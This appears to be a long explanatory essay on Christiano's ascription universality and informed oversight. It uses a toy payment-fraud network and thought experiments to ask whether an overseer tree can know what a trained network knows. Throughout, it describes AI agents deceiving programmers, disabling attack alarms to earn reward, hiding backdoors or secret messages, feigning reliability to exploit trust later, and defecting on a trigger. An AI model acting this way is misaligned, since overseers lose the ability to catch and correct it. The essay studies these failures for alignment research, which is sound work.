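Let X be 1 if a payment comes from a stolen account and 0 if it doesn't. The judge knows the numbers in the table but not which payment is under discussion. As before, 𝔼ᴬ is what the tree states and 𝔼ᶜ is what the observer ascribes to the network. If the judge hears only the tree's answer about theft, then

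𝔼[X | 𝔼ᴬ[X] ≈ 0.3] = 90/300 = 0.3

This matches what the tree said, so the tree passes. But Φ can also mention the network's beliefs. If the judge learns that the network's belief about this payment is around 0.9, only the first column of the table is left:

𝔼[X | 𝔼ᴬ[X] ≈ 0.3 and 𝔼ᶜ[X] ≈ 0.9] = 90/100 = 0.9

The tree's answer is still 0.3. The two sides of Christiano's formula differ by 0.6, so the tree doesn't dominate the network. If the judge had instead learned that the network's belief was near 0, the judge would have expected 0, and the tree's answer would have been too high by 0.3.

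These errors cancel on average, because a third of the payments have an error of 0.6 in one direction and two thirds have an error of 0.3 in the other. Of the payments to which the tree assigned 0.3, 30% came from stolen accounts. Like Ana with her one coin, the tree is well calibrated and still fails. It fails this way whenever the network has a belief that the judge trusts and that varies between cases the tree can't distinguish. Using more people, or more careful ones, to do the arithmetic doesn't change the result.

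Christiano accepts in *Towards formalizing universality* that a universal overseer must know every fact the judge knows, so an overseer can fail his definition just because the judge knows something it hasn't been told. But the tree fails here even if the judge has never looked at h1 and doesn't know what it responds to. The judge only has to know that the network's beliefs about theft are reliable.

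Suppose someone gives the tree a similar hint: one of the two hidden values tracks theft, and no payment from a stolen account was held unless that value was 1. The people in the tree consider both values equally likely to be the one. If it is h1, the chance of theft is 0.9 when h1 is 1. If it is h2, the 90 thefts are spread over 200 payments, so the chance is 0.45 when h2 is 1. The people in the tree would now estimate 0.45 for a payment with h1 = 1 and 0.225 for a payment with h2 = 1. These estimates are better, but the judge who hears about the network's belief still expects 0.9 in the first case and 0 in the second. The people in the tree have every number in the calculation, but they don't know that h1 is the value that tracks theft.

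### Asking the network

A tree that can run a network on one input can run it on any other, so perhaps it should run the network on the question about theft and return its output.

This isn't possible with the payment network, which accepts only three numbers, each 0 or 1, and so can't take a question as input. Its only output indicates whether to hold the payment. The bank could add a second output and train it to report theft, but it would need old payments that someone had already marked as theft or not theft. The tree would then be emulating a different network, which would not help explain h1 in the original.

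A language model does accept questions, and a tree can reproduce its answers word for word. This covers one way of ascribing beliefs to the model, which is to treat its answers as its beliefs. But the overseer has to do better than every reasonable ascription, including those based on the model's internal values, and training can make a network's answers differ from what it computes internally. Suppose the bank trains a chatbot on customers' ratings, and customers give poor ratings to any message that mentions theft. The chatbot may learn to recognise stolen accounts, because that helps it predict what customers will ask next, and also learn to answer "no" when asked whether an account is stolen. A tree that passed on this answer would do worse than one that ignored the chatbot and answered 0.3.

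In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger describes deception as one of the most obvious ways for a system to fail the criterion. If an AI is trying to deceive its programmers, an observer who ascribed beliefs to its hidden reasoning would learn things that the programmers can't get from its output. A tree of people that emulated such an AI would produce the same deceptive output, even though every person in it honestly followed instructions.

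### Does the whole tree know?

Another defense is that the tree as a whole knows about the theft, even if nobody in it does. This argument is much older than HCH.

In A. Dneprov's 1961 story *The Game*, fourteen hundred young mathematicians at a congress sit in marked sections of a stadium. Each takes a binary number from a neighbour, adds another number to it or cuts off some of its digits, and passes on the result. They do this for about four hours without knowing why. The next day the organiser tells them that they acted as the parts of a Soviet computer called Ural and together translated a sentence into Russian from Portuguese, which none of them speaks.

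Zarubin thinks this proves that machines can't think. Golovin, a delegate, objects that each participant had only done the job of a neuron, and that "a thought is the joint product of numerous neurons!" Zarubin answers that the air in the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the participants could conceive of.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known version of the argument, which has only one person in it. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He can't read Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in, and he can follow the rules by looking only at the symbols' shapes. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are a story and some questions about it. With good enough rules, his answers look just like those of a native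 speaker.

Searle was responding to claims about programs, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer correctly that he didn't, although the story never says so. Some AI researchers held that a program like this literally understood the story. Searle argued that he could run the program himself without understanding the story.

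The most common response, known as the systems reply, is Golovin's. It grants that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but holds that the whole system does, including the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and do all the calculations in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know any Chinese.

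Many philosophers were not convinced, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several of their objections. Jack Copeland considered a gym full of people simulating a brain, and argued that even if none of them understands, it doesn't follow that the whole simulation doesn't. David Cole and Ned Block argued that a man who had memorised the rules would have something like multiple personalities, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head. Cole also imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. The neurons might wrongly think it absurd that together they produced someone who understands English.

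The payment tree fails even if Golovin was right that the tree as a whole knows the payment (1, 1, 0) comes from a stolen account. When someone asks the tree, it outputs 0.3. Christiano's standard counts only knowledge the overseer can state, so this unstated knowledge doesn't count.

The systems reply makes the tree harder to defend. The tree and the network carry out the same calculation, so if that calculation is enough for the tree to know about the theft, it is enough for the network too, as the observer said when ascribing the belief to h1. Hubinger's version of the standard compares what a system states with everything else an observer could ascribe to it, so a tree that knows about the theft but can't report it fails.

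Searle's room also differs from the payment tree in that many people can read its output, which is in Chinese. If the language L includes Chinese, someone can ask the room whether the man ate the hamburger and get a correct answer. Christiano would credit the room with that belief whether or not anything in the room understands it. Searle objected that the room gives good answers without understanding them, whereas the payment tree gives no useful answer about theft. One can therefore reject everything Searle concluded about minds and still accept that the tree falls short. A tree with no inner life would meet the standard if the bank could learn from it what an informed observer learns from h1.

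### Handing over the hidden values

The person at the top of the tree does at least see h1. That person could report that h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, and leave the question about theft to whoever is asking.

This is a true statement in English, but it is about the network, not the account. A judge who knows what h1 means can turn it into a probability of theft, but then the judge has supplied the interpretation. The overseer's own answer to "Does this payment come from a stolen account?" is still 0.3.

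Reporting the hidden value even makes the failure easier to show, because the judge no longer has to be told what the network believes for the two sides of the formula to differ. The tree's own statements are enough. If the tree says that h1 is 1 and that the probability of theft is 0.3, a judge who knows the numbers in the table expects X to be 0.9. The two statements conflict given the table, but nobody in the tree can tell.

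The tree gets no credit for merely producing a number that contains the relevant information, because the inputs contain that information too. Anyone with x1 and x2 can work out h1. If handing over uninterpreted numbers counted as knowing what they imply, the tree could meet the standard by handing over the inputs and weights without doing any arithmetic. Similarly, a photograph contains everything that an image classifier could detect in it, but a clerk can photocopy it without knowing whether it shows a dog.

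One more sentence would fix the payment tree: "If h1 is 1, the account has probably been stolen." With that and the figure of 0.9, the tree would give the same answers about theft as the network, 0.9 or 0 as appropriate. The tree can't get this sentence from the arithmetic, which would be the same if h1 had tracked something else, such as customers on holiday. It would have to compare h1 with facts about the accounts. That could be done in an afternoon for a network with two hidden values, but a network with 12 layers of 512 units has 6,144 of them, and some may not stand for anything that English has a word for.

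### Trusting something because it works

Christiano's standard does not require the overseer to understand everything the network does. He explained this in an exchange that began with a question about the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan.

Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, often through flashes of insight he couldn't explain, and other mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. When asked how he had solved a puzzle about house numbers, he said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on). He asked himself which one, and the answer came to mind. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu imagined an AI theorem prover that reasoned this way. Zhu accepted that people could check its results by breaking the proofs into explicit steps, but saw no reason to think that such steps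 could reproduce the intuitions behind the results. HCH would therefore seem to fail if it had to reproduce those intuitions.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, guessed in the comments that HCH would have to reverse engineer the theorem prover, working out how and why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way. When Dai raised the matter again in March 2019, Christiano gave a more permissive answer, saying that a universal overseer may use an intuition "because it works".

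For example, suppose the theorem prover has proposed a thousand formulas, and mathematicians have proved all of them. A tree can emulate the program, read off formula number 1,001 and rate it very likely true. The program's record, which is as available to the tree as to anyone else, supports that rating even without an account of where the formula came from.

According to Christiano, the overseer must do more when the intuition also reflects facts about the world that nobody can turn into predictions and check against the same record. In his example, someone learns to trust Ramanujan's intuitions by comparing them with proofs, but the same intuitions suggest many other things that no one can verify. Similarly, if the payment network's "hold" decisions have matched those of the bank's staff for years, the tree can repeat them with confidence and without interpreting anything. But the staff's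 marks don't include their reasons, so the tree can't learn from this record which payments involve theft.

Even when a claim can't be checked directly, the overseer can sometimes support it with ordinary probabilistic reasoning. Call the process that produces the claims P, and compare two hypotheses:

- P outputs true statements.
- P outputs true statements only in the cases that someone can check.

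Both hypotheses predict a perfect record, so by Bayes' rule, any number of successful checks leaves the odds between them unchanged. Christiano's argument therefore depends on the first hypothesis having a higher prior probability, for instance because it is simpler. If it does, people in the tree can make the same argument, and they can ask as a subquestion whether P has output true statements in the past.

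Dai worried that the second hypothesis could end up with a probability of almost 50%, which would be too dangerous in a scheme that relies on such judgments repeatedly. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. A figure like that would follow if the two hypotheses started out almost equally likely, but neither Dai nor Christiano proposed a way to set the starting odds. Dai's point about repetition still applies at much better odds. If a scheme relies on 100 such processes, and each independently has a 99% chance of being trustworthy outside the cases people can check, the chance that all of them are trustworthy is only about 37%.

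Christiano's other reply was that a process that is reliable only where people check it probably isn't catastrophic unless it is actively trying to push things off course. The hardest case for him is a process that pursues its own goals and outputs true statements to earn trust it can later exploit. Its record looks just like that of a process that is simply reliable, so to tell them apart, the overseer has to know something about the process's internals that the outputs don't reveal. A tree that emulates the process carries out all of its internal steps, including the scheming, but nobody in the tree knows what the steps are about.

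Dai took this to mean that an overseer only needs to understand a model well enough to make sure it isn't doing anything malign. Christiano disagreed, replying that the overseer needs to know the facts the model knows, whether or not the model is malign. He added that this still requires less than fully understanding what the model is doing. In the payment network, the overseer has to be able to report a probable theft, but it doesn't have to explain why training produced two hidden values instead of three.

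### When emulation is enough

Blind emulation is enough when the computation's outputs contain, in human-readable language, everything an observer would have good reason to ascribe to it. The tree then repeats those outputs, and the judge has nothing more to learn from the computation. The tree also needs access to the evidence that makes the outputs trustworthy, such as the theorem prover's record.

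Christiano's example is linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. In its simplest form it predicts a quantity y from a quantity x with the formula

y = ax + b

The method picks the a and b that minimize the squared errors of the predictions. *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* points out that the best values can be computed directly, without the kind of search used to train a neural network.

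Suppose a bank wants to predict how many complaints it will get in an hour from the number of payments it processes, in thousands. In three earlier hours it processed 1, 2 and 3 thousand payments and received 2, 4 and 3 complaints. The best line is y = 0.5x + 2, so it predicts 4 complaints for an hour with 4 thousand payments. A clerk who computes this by hand can report both the prediction and the rule behind it, that each extra thousand payments adds half a complaint. The regression has no intermediate value like h1 that stands for something else. Christiano thinks that linear regression "probably doesn't know anything you don't", but running it is much easier than designing a good linear model by hand. So an automatic method can be useful to people without containing knowledge they lack.

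Simple, untrained algorithms can be just as harmless. A commenter on Christiano's original post suggested that an observer could say that quicksort, a common sorting method, believes that 5 is less than 6. Anyone who carries out quicksort by hand has to compare the two numbers, so they know this too.

Christiano's "probably" is still needed, because a regression can have many inputs. Suppose the bank predicts its losses from 5,000 facts about each account, and the largest coefficients belong to facts that are common among customers of one branch, where an employee has been selling passwords. An observer could then have good reason to say that the regression has captured the branch's effect on losses. The bank's analysts could read all 5,000 coefficients and reproduce every prediction exactly without being able to say that the branch was involved.

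## What goes wrong if the overseer only matches the network's outputs?

In Christiano's main example, a company trains an AI agent to defend its computers and rewards it whenever it looks as though nobody has attacked them. Training searches for an agent whose actions earn high rewards, and an agent can earn them by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack.

Watching the agent closely doesn't fix this. The company can log every bit the agent sends, but someone reading the log would learn almost nothing about what harm those bits will do. The company could also give a tree of people the agent's weights and have them emulate it blindly. They would have every number inside the agent, but they would arrive at the same action it proposed. If they scored the agent by whether the two actions match, every action would get full marks, including disabling the alarm.

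### Scoring what the overseer can't see

To reward the right actions, the overseer has to learn everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is. This problem, called informed oversight, is older than Christiano's definition of universality. The Arbital article *Informed oversight* (2016) describes a strong agent B that scores the actions of a weaker agent A. B wants the actions to do well by some measure U. If A can't foresee any errors in B's scores, A gets the best score by doing what is best according to U. But A may foresee errors even if B is smarter, because while choosing the action, A may have thought of things that B never considered.

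For example, A draws pictures of cats, and B wants pictures with no secret message hidden in the pixels. If B can't detect such messages, it has to give pictures with and without them the same score. A comment on the article points out that A could prove a picture contains a message by revealing it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. The overseer needs the arguments against an action, and the agent has little reason to supply them.

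Christiano's example of a computer design with a hidden backdoor has the same structure. Suppose a fast design is worth 10 if it is safe and −90 if it has a backdoor, and a slower, safe design is worth 5. The agent knows that its fast design has a backdoor. The overseer can't tell, and thinks that 1% of such designs have one, so it values the fast design at

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9

The overseer therefore gives the agent 9 for the fast design with the backdoor and 5 for the safe design. An overseer that dominated the agent would know about the backdoor and score the fast design at −90.

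Christiano has a general argument for this. Let the reward for each action be the overseer's expectation of U, and put the difference between two actions, a₁ and a₂, into the formula for dominance:

𝔼[U(a₁) − U(a₂) | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[U(a₁) − U(a₂)] | Φ]

If Φ includes the fact that the overseer gives a₁ the higher reward, the right side is positive. The left side must then be positive too, so the judge also expects a₁ to be better, whatever else Φ reveals about the agent's beliefs. An agent that always picks the action with the higher reward will pick the one the judge prefers.

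Even a universal overseer may not ensure that an agent always behaves well. An agent might behave well throughout training, then turn against its users when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a product of two very large primes. The overseer could miss this because it only has to know what the agent knows now, and the agent may not yet "know" that it will turn against them. Christiano would add a separate search for situations in which the agent would misbehave. The searcher could describe such a situation as "the agent has seen the factors" without having to find them.

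### Why more computing power isn't enough

Wei Dai wasn't sure this was a problem. In amplification, the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. Dai asked why the overseer shouldn't just give an action a low rating if it can't understand why the action is good. The agent would then be no more capable than its overseer, but the next round of amplification would improve both.

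Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. One example he has used is an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design and justifies it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can reject it and give up a large class of useful actions. A stronger overseer might eventually follow the argument, but by then the agent would be making other proposals that rest on harder arguments. He also doubted that actions divide neatly into those people understand and those they don't, since any action has consequences nobody has thought about.

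Dai then guessed that the difficulty was memory, since the agent has absorbed information from all its past training while the overseer judges each action afresh. If so, the overseer might just need access to the training data. Christiano agreed that this gives some reason for hope. But training has shaped the agent's weights to reflect whatever regularities helped, and the people in the tree may not find the same regularities by reasoning explicitly about the same data. Extra computing power helps only if they know what to use it for, and blind emulation uses a great deal of it without finding any of those regularities.

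Dai also suggested that the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the action itself. Christiano answered that someone who works out a sophisticated plan normally understands why it works. The exceptions are people who get lucky and people who find the plan by running a very powerful search, which he considers dangerous for the same reason. A tree that blindly emulates a trained network is using the result of such a search.

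William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, examined rewarding the agent for informative explanations as well as for good actions. The two rewards conflict when a good explanation would lower the action's rating. In the computer example, admitting to the backdoor would lower the rating by 99 points, so the bonus for honesty would have to be larger than that. But with a bonus that large, the agent could get more reward by choosing actions that give it a lot to explain.

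Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* asks for much less. The overseer only has to catch forbidden actions occasionally, as long as it makes the penalty larger when the chance of catching them is smaller. If it catches one backdoor in a thousand, a penalty of 9,000 is enough to make the backdoored design's expected reward negative:

0.999 × 9 − 0.001 × 9,000 = −0.009

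This could work for an overseer that knows far less than the agent, but not for a blind tree, which can't recognise any backdoors. If the tree accused designs at random, safe designs would get the penalty as often as backdoored ones.

### A tree with the network's aims

A tree that gets its answers by emulating a network also copies the network's flaws. Suppose a thief changes one weight in the bank's payment network so that h1 no longer counts against a payment, and the output becomes y = ReLU(1 − h2). The payment (1, 1, 0), which the bank used to hold, now goes through. Three honest people emulating the tampered network would approve it too. Letting them refuse instructions wouldn't help, because each of them sees only a reasonable sum.

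Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He called a tree in which nobody sees the whole picture a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment. If good people operate the parts of a Turing machine without understanding what it does, their goodness doesn't carry over to the machine. He asked how people who each work for one day, barely long enough to learn algebra, could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. The only way he could see was for them to run a smarter program without understanding it.

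Christiano agreed that well-meaning people can carry out harmful optimization, and he wasn't assuming that a system made of good parts must be good. He planned to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization and combine them in ways that add capability without introducing any. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far people can break difficult thinking into pieces, and he hoped to settle this with experiments on simple tasks.

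Hubinger is more optimistic that the tree is aligned. He argued that HCH is "just a bunch of humans after all", and that the case for alignment is strong if one can instruct them not to run arbitrary Turing machines. One commenter replied that human society is also a bunch of humans, and it often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do.

Another commenter asked how people who can each read only a small amount could do complex tasks without running Turing machines. Hubinger said this was an objection to the tree's capability, not its alignment, and that there were many good reasons to doubt its capability. A further reply pointed out that alignment is easy if capability doesn't matter, because everyone can be told to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger accepted this and said he meant that a tree of carefully instructed people is more likely to fall short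 in capability than in alignment.

This leaves a gap between two arguments for HCH. In the proofs that it can solve very hard problems, including Hubinger's own, each person carries out steps of a Turing machine. The argument for its safety relies on forbidding this, so the two arguments are about different trees. The tree that runs a Turing machine can match any network, but it takes on the network's aims. Nobody has proved that the tree with the ban, which may well be safe, can match a network. The reason for the ban still applies to a trained network, even though it is not an arbitrary Turing machine, because the people would be running a program they don't understand.

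The ban would also be hard to follow. Someone who has to add two numbers and subtract 1 can't tell whether the calculation is part of a household budget or a neural network. The people who assign the arithmetic would have to enforce the ban, so they would need to be able to tell a long calculation they understand from one they don't. One commenter thought that writing such restrictions without severely limiting what the system can do could take significant additional alignment work.

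### Filtering the tree's reasoning

Christiano thought a ban on emulation would still leave some dangers. In a tree of, say, 10¹⁰⁰ people, ideas that are good at spreading could crowd out the rest, and this selection could be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans. He proposed a filter that examines the tree's transcript, a record of every question, subquestion and answer, before anyone uses the result.

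The filter first queries a tree for the best argument that the transcript is problematic, then checks whether the transcript should count as problematic given that argument. It does this three times and takes a majority vote. If the transcript fails, the system returns a special symbol in place of the answer. The trees that do the checking also go through the filter.

*Universality and the "Filter"* (2021), written under Hubinger's guidance, calls the two stages Info and Trouble and illustrates them with a parable. A social welfare team with ten years of successes proposes turning everyone's skin blue, because the plan scores higher on its metrics than any of its earlier proposals. A human council trusts the team's record and approves the plan, with terrible results. In another version, Info looks beyond the metrics to medical data and literature, and Trouble stops the plan after four people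 have turned blue.

A commenter asked why this would be better than telling the human overseers to be more careful. The parable can't be used to answer that, because its author stipulates that Info knows more than the council. The author also admits that nobody has formally defined the filter, and leaves open what Info and Trouble are.

The majority vote is easier to assess. Suppose a tree has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, and each of the three checks needs a tree ten times as large, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong. The chance that at least two checks fail is then about 3 × (1/1,000)², or three in a million. As with votes on arithmetic, this holds only if the failures are independent, but a passage in the transcript that misleads one check may mislead all three.

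Christiano hopes universality will handle such cases. If some part of the tree's reasoning is trying to subvert the tree, that part must in some sense know why the attempt could work. A filter that dominates this reasoning will also know this, and can reject the transcript.

A filter that only repeats the arithmetic would approve the tampered payment network. The network's transcript reads "1 + 1 − 1 = 1", then "0", then "1 − 0 = 1". Every line is correct, so increasing the number of checks from three to three thousand would not change the result.

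### Everything the network knows, or only what bears on harm?

A less demanding standard, like the one Dai suggested, would be enough if the overseer only had to prevent harm.

Some tasks favor the narrower standard. Suppose an AI runs a power plant, and the main worry is that it will tamper with the meters or buy electricity and pass it off as its own output. People can check for this without knowing most of what the AI knows about turbines. But they may miss harm outside the plant, where they aren't measuring anything.

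Yudkowsky gives a sharper example of harm that a test can miss. An AI writes a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The solution is easy to check, but the program also manipulates the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. Christiano answered that a smarter overseer with enough insight into the AI's thinking could detect side effects the AI was optimizing for. The overseer wouldn't need to discover every side effect of the program or know everything else the AI knows.

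Training also has purposes other than avoiding harm. Suppose the agent has two computer designs, both without backdoors, and knows that one will break down within a year. An overseer that only knows about backdoors gives them the same score, so the agent has no incentive to offer the better one. Christiano makes this point about competitiveness, arguing that if a model can predict good consequences that its overseer can't, training won't lead the model to use that knowledge to help. Similarly, in his earlier example of an AI that plagiarizes when asked for original art, the overseer rewards the wrong thing, though the result isn't catastrophic.

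It can also be hard to tell in advance which knowledge is relevant to harm. An empty field on a payment form looks like a clerical matter, so the bank might tell its overseer to ignore h2. If thieves later leave that field blank, the overseer will miss the one hidden value that could have warned the bank.

Informed oversight falls in between, requiring the overseer to know whatever the agent knows that affects how good its action is. An overseer that can only veto actions could manage with less, but one that has to choose between two safe designs needs to know which will last. How much this narrows what the overseer must know depends on the agent's job. An agent that only screens payments may know little that matters elsewhere, whereas almost anything an agent that runs the whole bank knows could affect one of its decisions.

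## What would the tree have to do beyond emulation, and can it afford to?

To score an agent's actions properly, a tree of people has to work out what the agent's network has learned, which it can't do just by running the network's arithmetic. An appendix to *Towards formalizing universality* sketches how HCH might do this for four kinds of computation. Christiano warns that the discussion is "extremely informal".

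In three of his cases, C searches for a program f that predicts the answers to a set of past questions, then runs f on new questions. The tree can see the past questions and their answers, and its task depends on how f works.

### Deduction

Suppose f reasons in explicit steps. Given a question and some background facts, it makes a few deductions from those facts and from axioms such as the rules of poker or "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". It then gives an answer consistent with its deductions. An observer can treat every statement along the way as one of C's beliefs.

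People who emulate this program can read its statements, but they don't know whether to believe them. To decide with Bayes' rule, they follow the deductions for the past questions and calculate how probable the known answers would be if the axioms were true, and how probable if they were false. If the answers are much more probable given the axioms, the axioms are probably true, and the people can believe what follows from them in a new case.

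For example, suppose the axiom about twitching implies that f should be right about whether Bob is bluffing 80% of the time, while a guess that ignored twitching would be right half the time. In 40 past hands, f was right 32 times. That record is about 2,200 times as likely if the axiom is true as if it is false. Even if the odds started at 100 to 1 against the axiom, they would now be about 22 to 1 in its favor. The starting odds for the axiom should be low, because a search over many programs will turn up some that did well by luck.

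### Modelling

Another program might answer questions by simulating a physical situation. It sets up a starting state, uses a model M of how things move to compute a later state, and reads the answer off that state. The tree can come to trust M in the same way as the axioms, by checking what M implies about the past questions.

Trusting M isn't always enough. In Christiano's extreme example, f simulates every atom in a room containing Alice and Bob. An observer might ascribe many beliefs about Alice and Bob to C, such as that Alice is smiling. Christiano admits it's unclear whether a "reasonable" ascription could go that far, but he assumes that some reasonable method does. The tree then has to work out that Alice is smiling from only a list of atoms.

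The tree needs a bridging hypothesis, a proposed correspondence between quantities inside the computation and facts about the world. For example, a certain cluster of atoms might be Alice, and a certain movement within it might be a smile. The tree would search through many such hypotheses and test each one. A good hypothesis should explain other things people know about the room, such as Bob's report that Alice seemed cheerful. It should also fit what people know about human beings in general, which rules out a correspondence that puts Alice in two places at once.

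The sentence that would have fixed the payment tree, "If h1 is 1, the account has probably been stolen", is a bridging hypothesis too. The bank could test it against accounts that customers later reported stolen.

Christiano hopes that finding the right correspondence won't be much harder than finding f was. A physics model that explains many facts about people must already contain some of the link between people and atoms. This hope is weaker for facts unrelated to the past questions. If those questions were all about the temperature of the room, f could answer them without any way of picking out Alice.

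### Alien reasoning

Christiano also imagines a program that works well but doesn't reason as people do. It makes the same kind of forecast every time, such as the probability that the stock market will rise today. It fills in a square matrix of numbers and outputs the one in the top left corner.

Each row, and the matching column, stands for a statement that may be true or false. X(0) might be "the market will rise today". The number in row i and column j stands for the probability that X(i) and X(j) are both true. Where row i meets column i, the number is simply the probability of X(i), so the top left corner holds the forecast. The rows have no labels, and f fills them in under rules that real probabilities would also obey:

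- If the context shows that X(i) is true, the probability that X(i) and X(j) are both true equals the probability of X(j).
- If X(i) and X(j) together imply X(k), then X(i) and X(j) can't both be true more often than X(i) and X(k) are.
- The matrix must be positive semidefinite. Count each X as 1 if true and 0 if false, take any weighted sum, such as 3X(1) − 2X(2), and square it. A square is never negative, so its average can't be negative either. The entries of the matrix determine this average, and it must come out at zero or more for every choice of weights.

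Many matrices satisfy the rules, and the program selects the one with the largest log-determinant. This is the logarithm of the determinant, a number computed from all the entries. For a matrix with two rows, (a, b) and (b, c), the determinant is ac − b².

For example, let X(1) be something certain, such as "the exchange is open", and let p be the probability that the market rises. The rows are then (p, p) and (p, 1), and the determinant is p − p². The determinant can't be negative, so p must lie between 0 and 1. It is largest when p is ½, so with no other information the program forecasts 50%.

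Now let X(2) be "the central bank will cut interest rates today", with probability q, and suppose the context shows that a cut would make the market rise. The rules force the matrix into this form:

| | X(0) | X(1) | X(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X(0) | p | p | q |
| X(1) | p | 1 | q |
| X(2) | q | q | q |

Its determinant is q(1 − p)(p − q). The three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is ⅓, which makes q = ⅓ and p = ⅔. The program now forecasts a 67% chance of a rise. It also computes a probability of ⅓ for a rate cut but never outputs it. An observer can ascribe that belief to C, but people who emulate f blindly see only an unlabelled ⅓ in the corner of a table.

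One argument for trusting this method is that, in the small example, it gives equal weight to the three remaining possibilities: a cut with a rise, a rise without a cut, and neither. But Christiano doesn't think the tree can rely on having such an argument. Finding it might be harder than finding f, and a version people could follow might be much longer than f. He also expects that some good ways of reasoning have no clean argument behind them. The tree therefore has to learn to trust the matrix from the program's success.

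The program's record shows that its forecasts are good, but the record only covers the top left corner. To say anything about interest rates, the tree needs a bridging hypothesis for the rows and a reason to think the other entries are accurate. Suppose it has found a promising set of labels. It could then explain what it sees in either of these ways:

- Under these labels, the program's rules match the constraints on real probabilities, and the program also happens to make good forecasts.
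- Under these labels, matrices with a large log-determinant describe how the world actually is.

The second explanation accounts for both facts, because a matrix that describes the world will obey the world's constraints and yield good forecasts. The first explanation needs a separate assumption to account for the good forecasts. If that assumption takes 30 extra bits to state, and each bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, the second explanation starts out about a billion times as probable. It also implies that the figure for a rate cut is accurate, so the tree could report it.

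The argument relies heavily on this advantage, which Christiano calls a "2-for-1", because both explanations predict the same record, so more successful forecasts won't help the tree choose between them. He hopes the second will be simpler exactly when people would, on reflection, believe what the matrix implies. But he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies here, and describes the discussion as "pretty speculative".

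### Deliberation

People sometimes trust a method that has hardly any track record. For example, a programmer who understands why some code should work needs only a little testing to catch small mistakes. Similarly, a trained agent might use methods that worked in training to derive new ones by reasoning, and adopt them with little or no testing.

Suppose C contains a process f that designs a new process g. The tree can't justify g by g's record, but it may be able to justify f by f's record. If the tree dominates f, it has whatever information f has about why g should work. It can then treat g as a new case and use everything it learned from f.

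Christiano was "tentatively optimistic" about agents that design other agents. He was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work", of which the matrix program is the clearest example.

### The price of understanding

Christiano's goal of an overseer with only k times the computation's budget has two versions, neither of which he has proved. In one, HCH with a perfect optimizer and a budget of kn should dominate the same system with a budget of n. In the other, HCH with advice and a budget of kn should dominate HCH without advice and a budget of n.

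Alex Zhu's theorem prover, which reasons like Ramanujan, is a hard test of this goal. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu wrote that he knew of no mathematician since Ramanujan who had reasoned in his style, although many have studied his notebooks. The comparison slightly understates the tree's chances, because the tree would have the prover's weights, while nobody could examine Ramanujan's neurons.

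Wei Dai, replying to Zhu, didn't see why the required budget should stay within a constant factor. He thought reverse engineering could easily take a super-linear or even super-polynomial budget, because the tree might have to disentangle convoluted algorithms and develop new theory to explain them. For the Ramanujan-like prover, the tree might have to develop a theory of logical uncertainty, for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. It would then have to work out how the prover uses an approximation to that theory to guide its search.

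These possibilities require very different amounts of compute. If a computation grows from n = 1,024 steps to n = 2,048, an overseer whose compute grows as kn needs twice as much. If its compute grows as n², it needs four times as much. If it grows as n^(log₂ n), which is one super-polynomial possibility, it needs about two million times as much.

The extra computation could come from the search for bridging hypotheses. A network with 6,144 hidden units has 6,144 candidates for the unit that tracks stolen accounts, but if the network spreads this information over ten units, there are about 2 × 10³¹ sets of ten to consider. Training a network doesn't require trying every setting of its weights, because a measure of error shows which small changes help. The search for bridging hypotheses needs a similar guide to avoid checking every set. Christiano's suggestion that f already contains part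 of the correspondence is only a reason to hope for one.

Another commenter suggested that the filter that checks the tree's transcript could reject any computation it can't understand within kn steps. This would take less computation, but it would exclude anything too opaque, probably including the Ramanujan-like prover. The commenter didn't think Christiano was proposing this.

Training improves a network through many small adjustments. If the overseer understands everything the network is doing throughout, Dai wrote, it is essentially programming the network by hand, by "gradually nudging" it from its starting point, and there are probably much more efficient ways to write the program. Dai concluded that iterated amplification might have less to do with machine learning than it seems, unless training comes to involve more than local adjustments or the overseer can keep the network safe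 without understanding everything in it.

Christiano later answered that an overseer may use an intuition "because it works". This weakens the analogy, since a programmer who copies in a tested module without knowing how it works hasn't written that module by hand. But the analogy still applies to whatever the overseer has to interpret. If that is most of the network, amplification loses much of the advantage of training.

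The four cases also rely on a conjecture that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation. Christiano needs a bridging hypothesis short enough for the tree to find and state, though he doesn't need a short argument for why the heuristic works. But a network might have learned thousands of unrelated regularities that each slightly improve its predictions. The shortest account of what they imply about the world could then be about as long as the network itself.

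### Debate and hidden flaws

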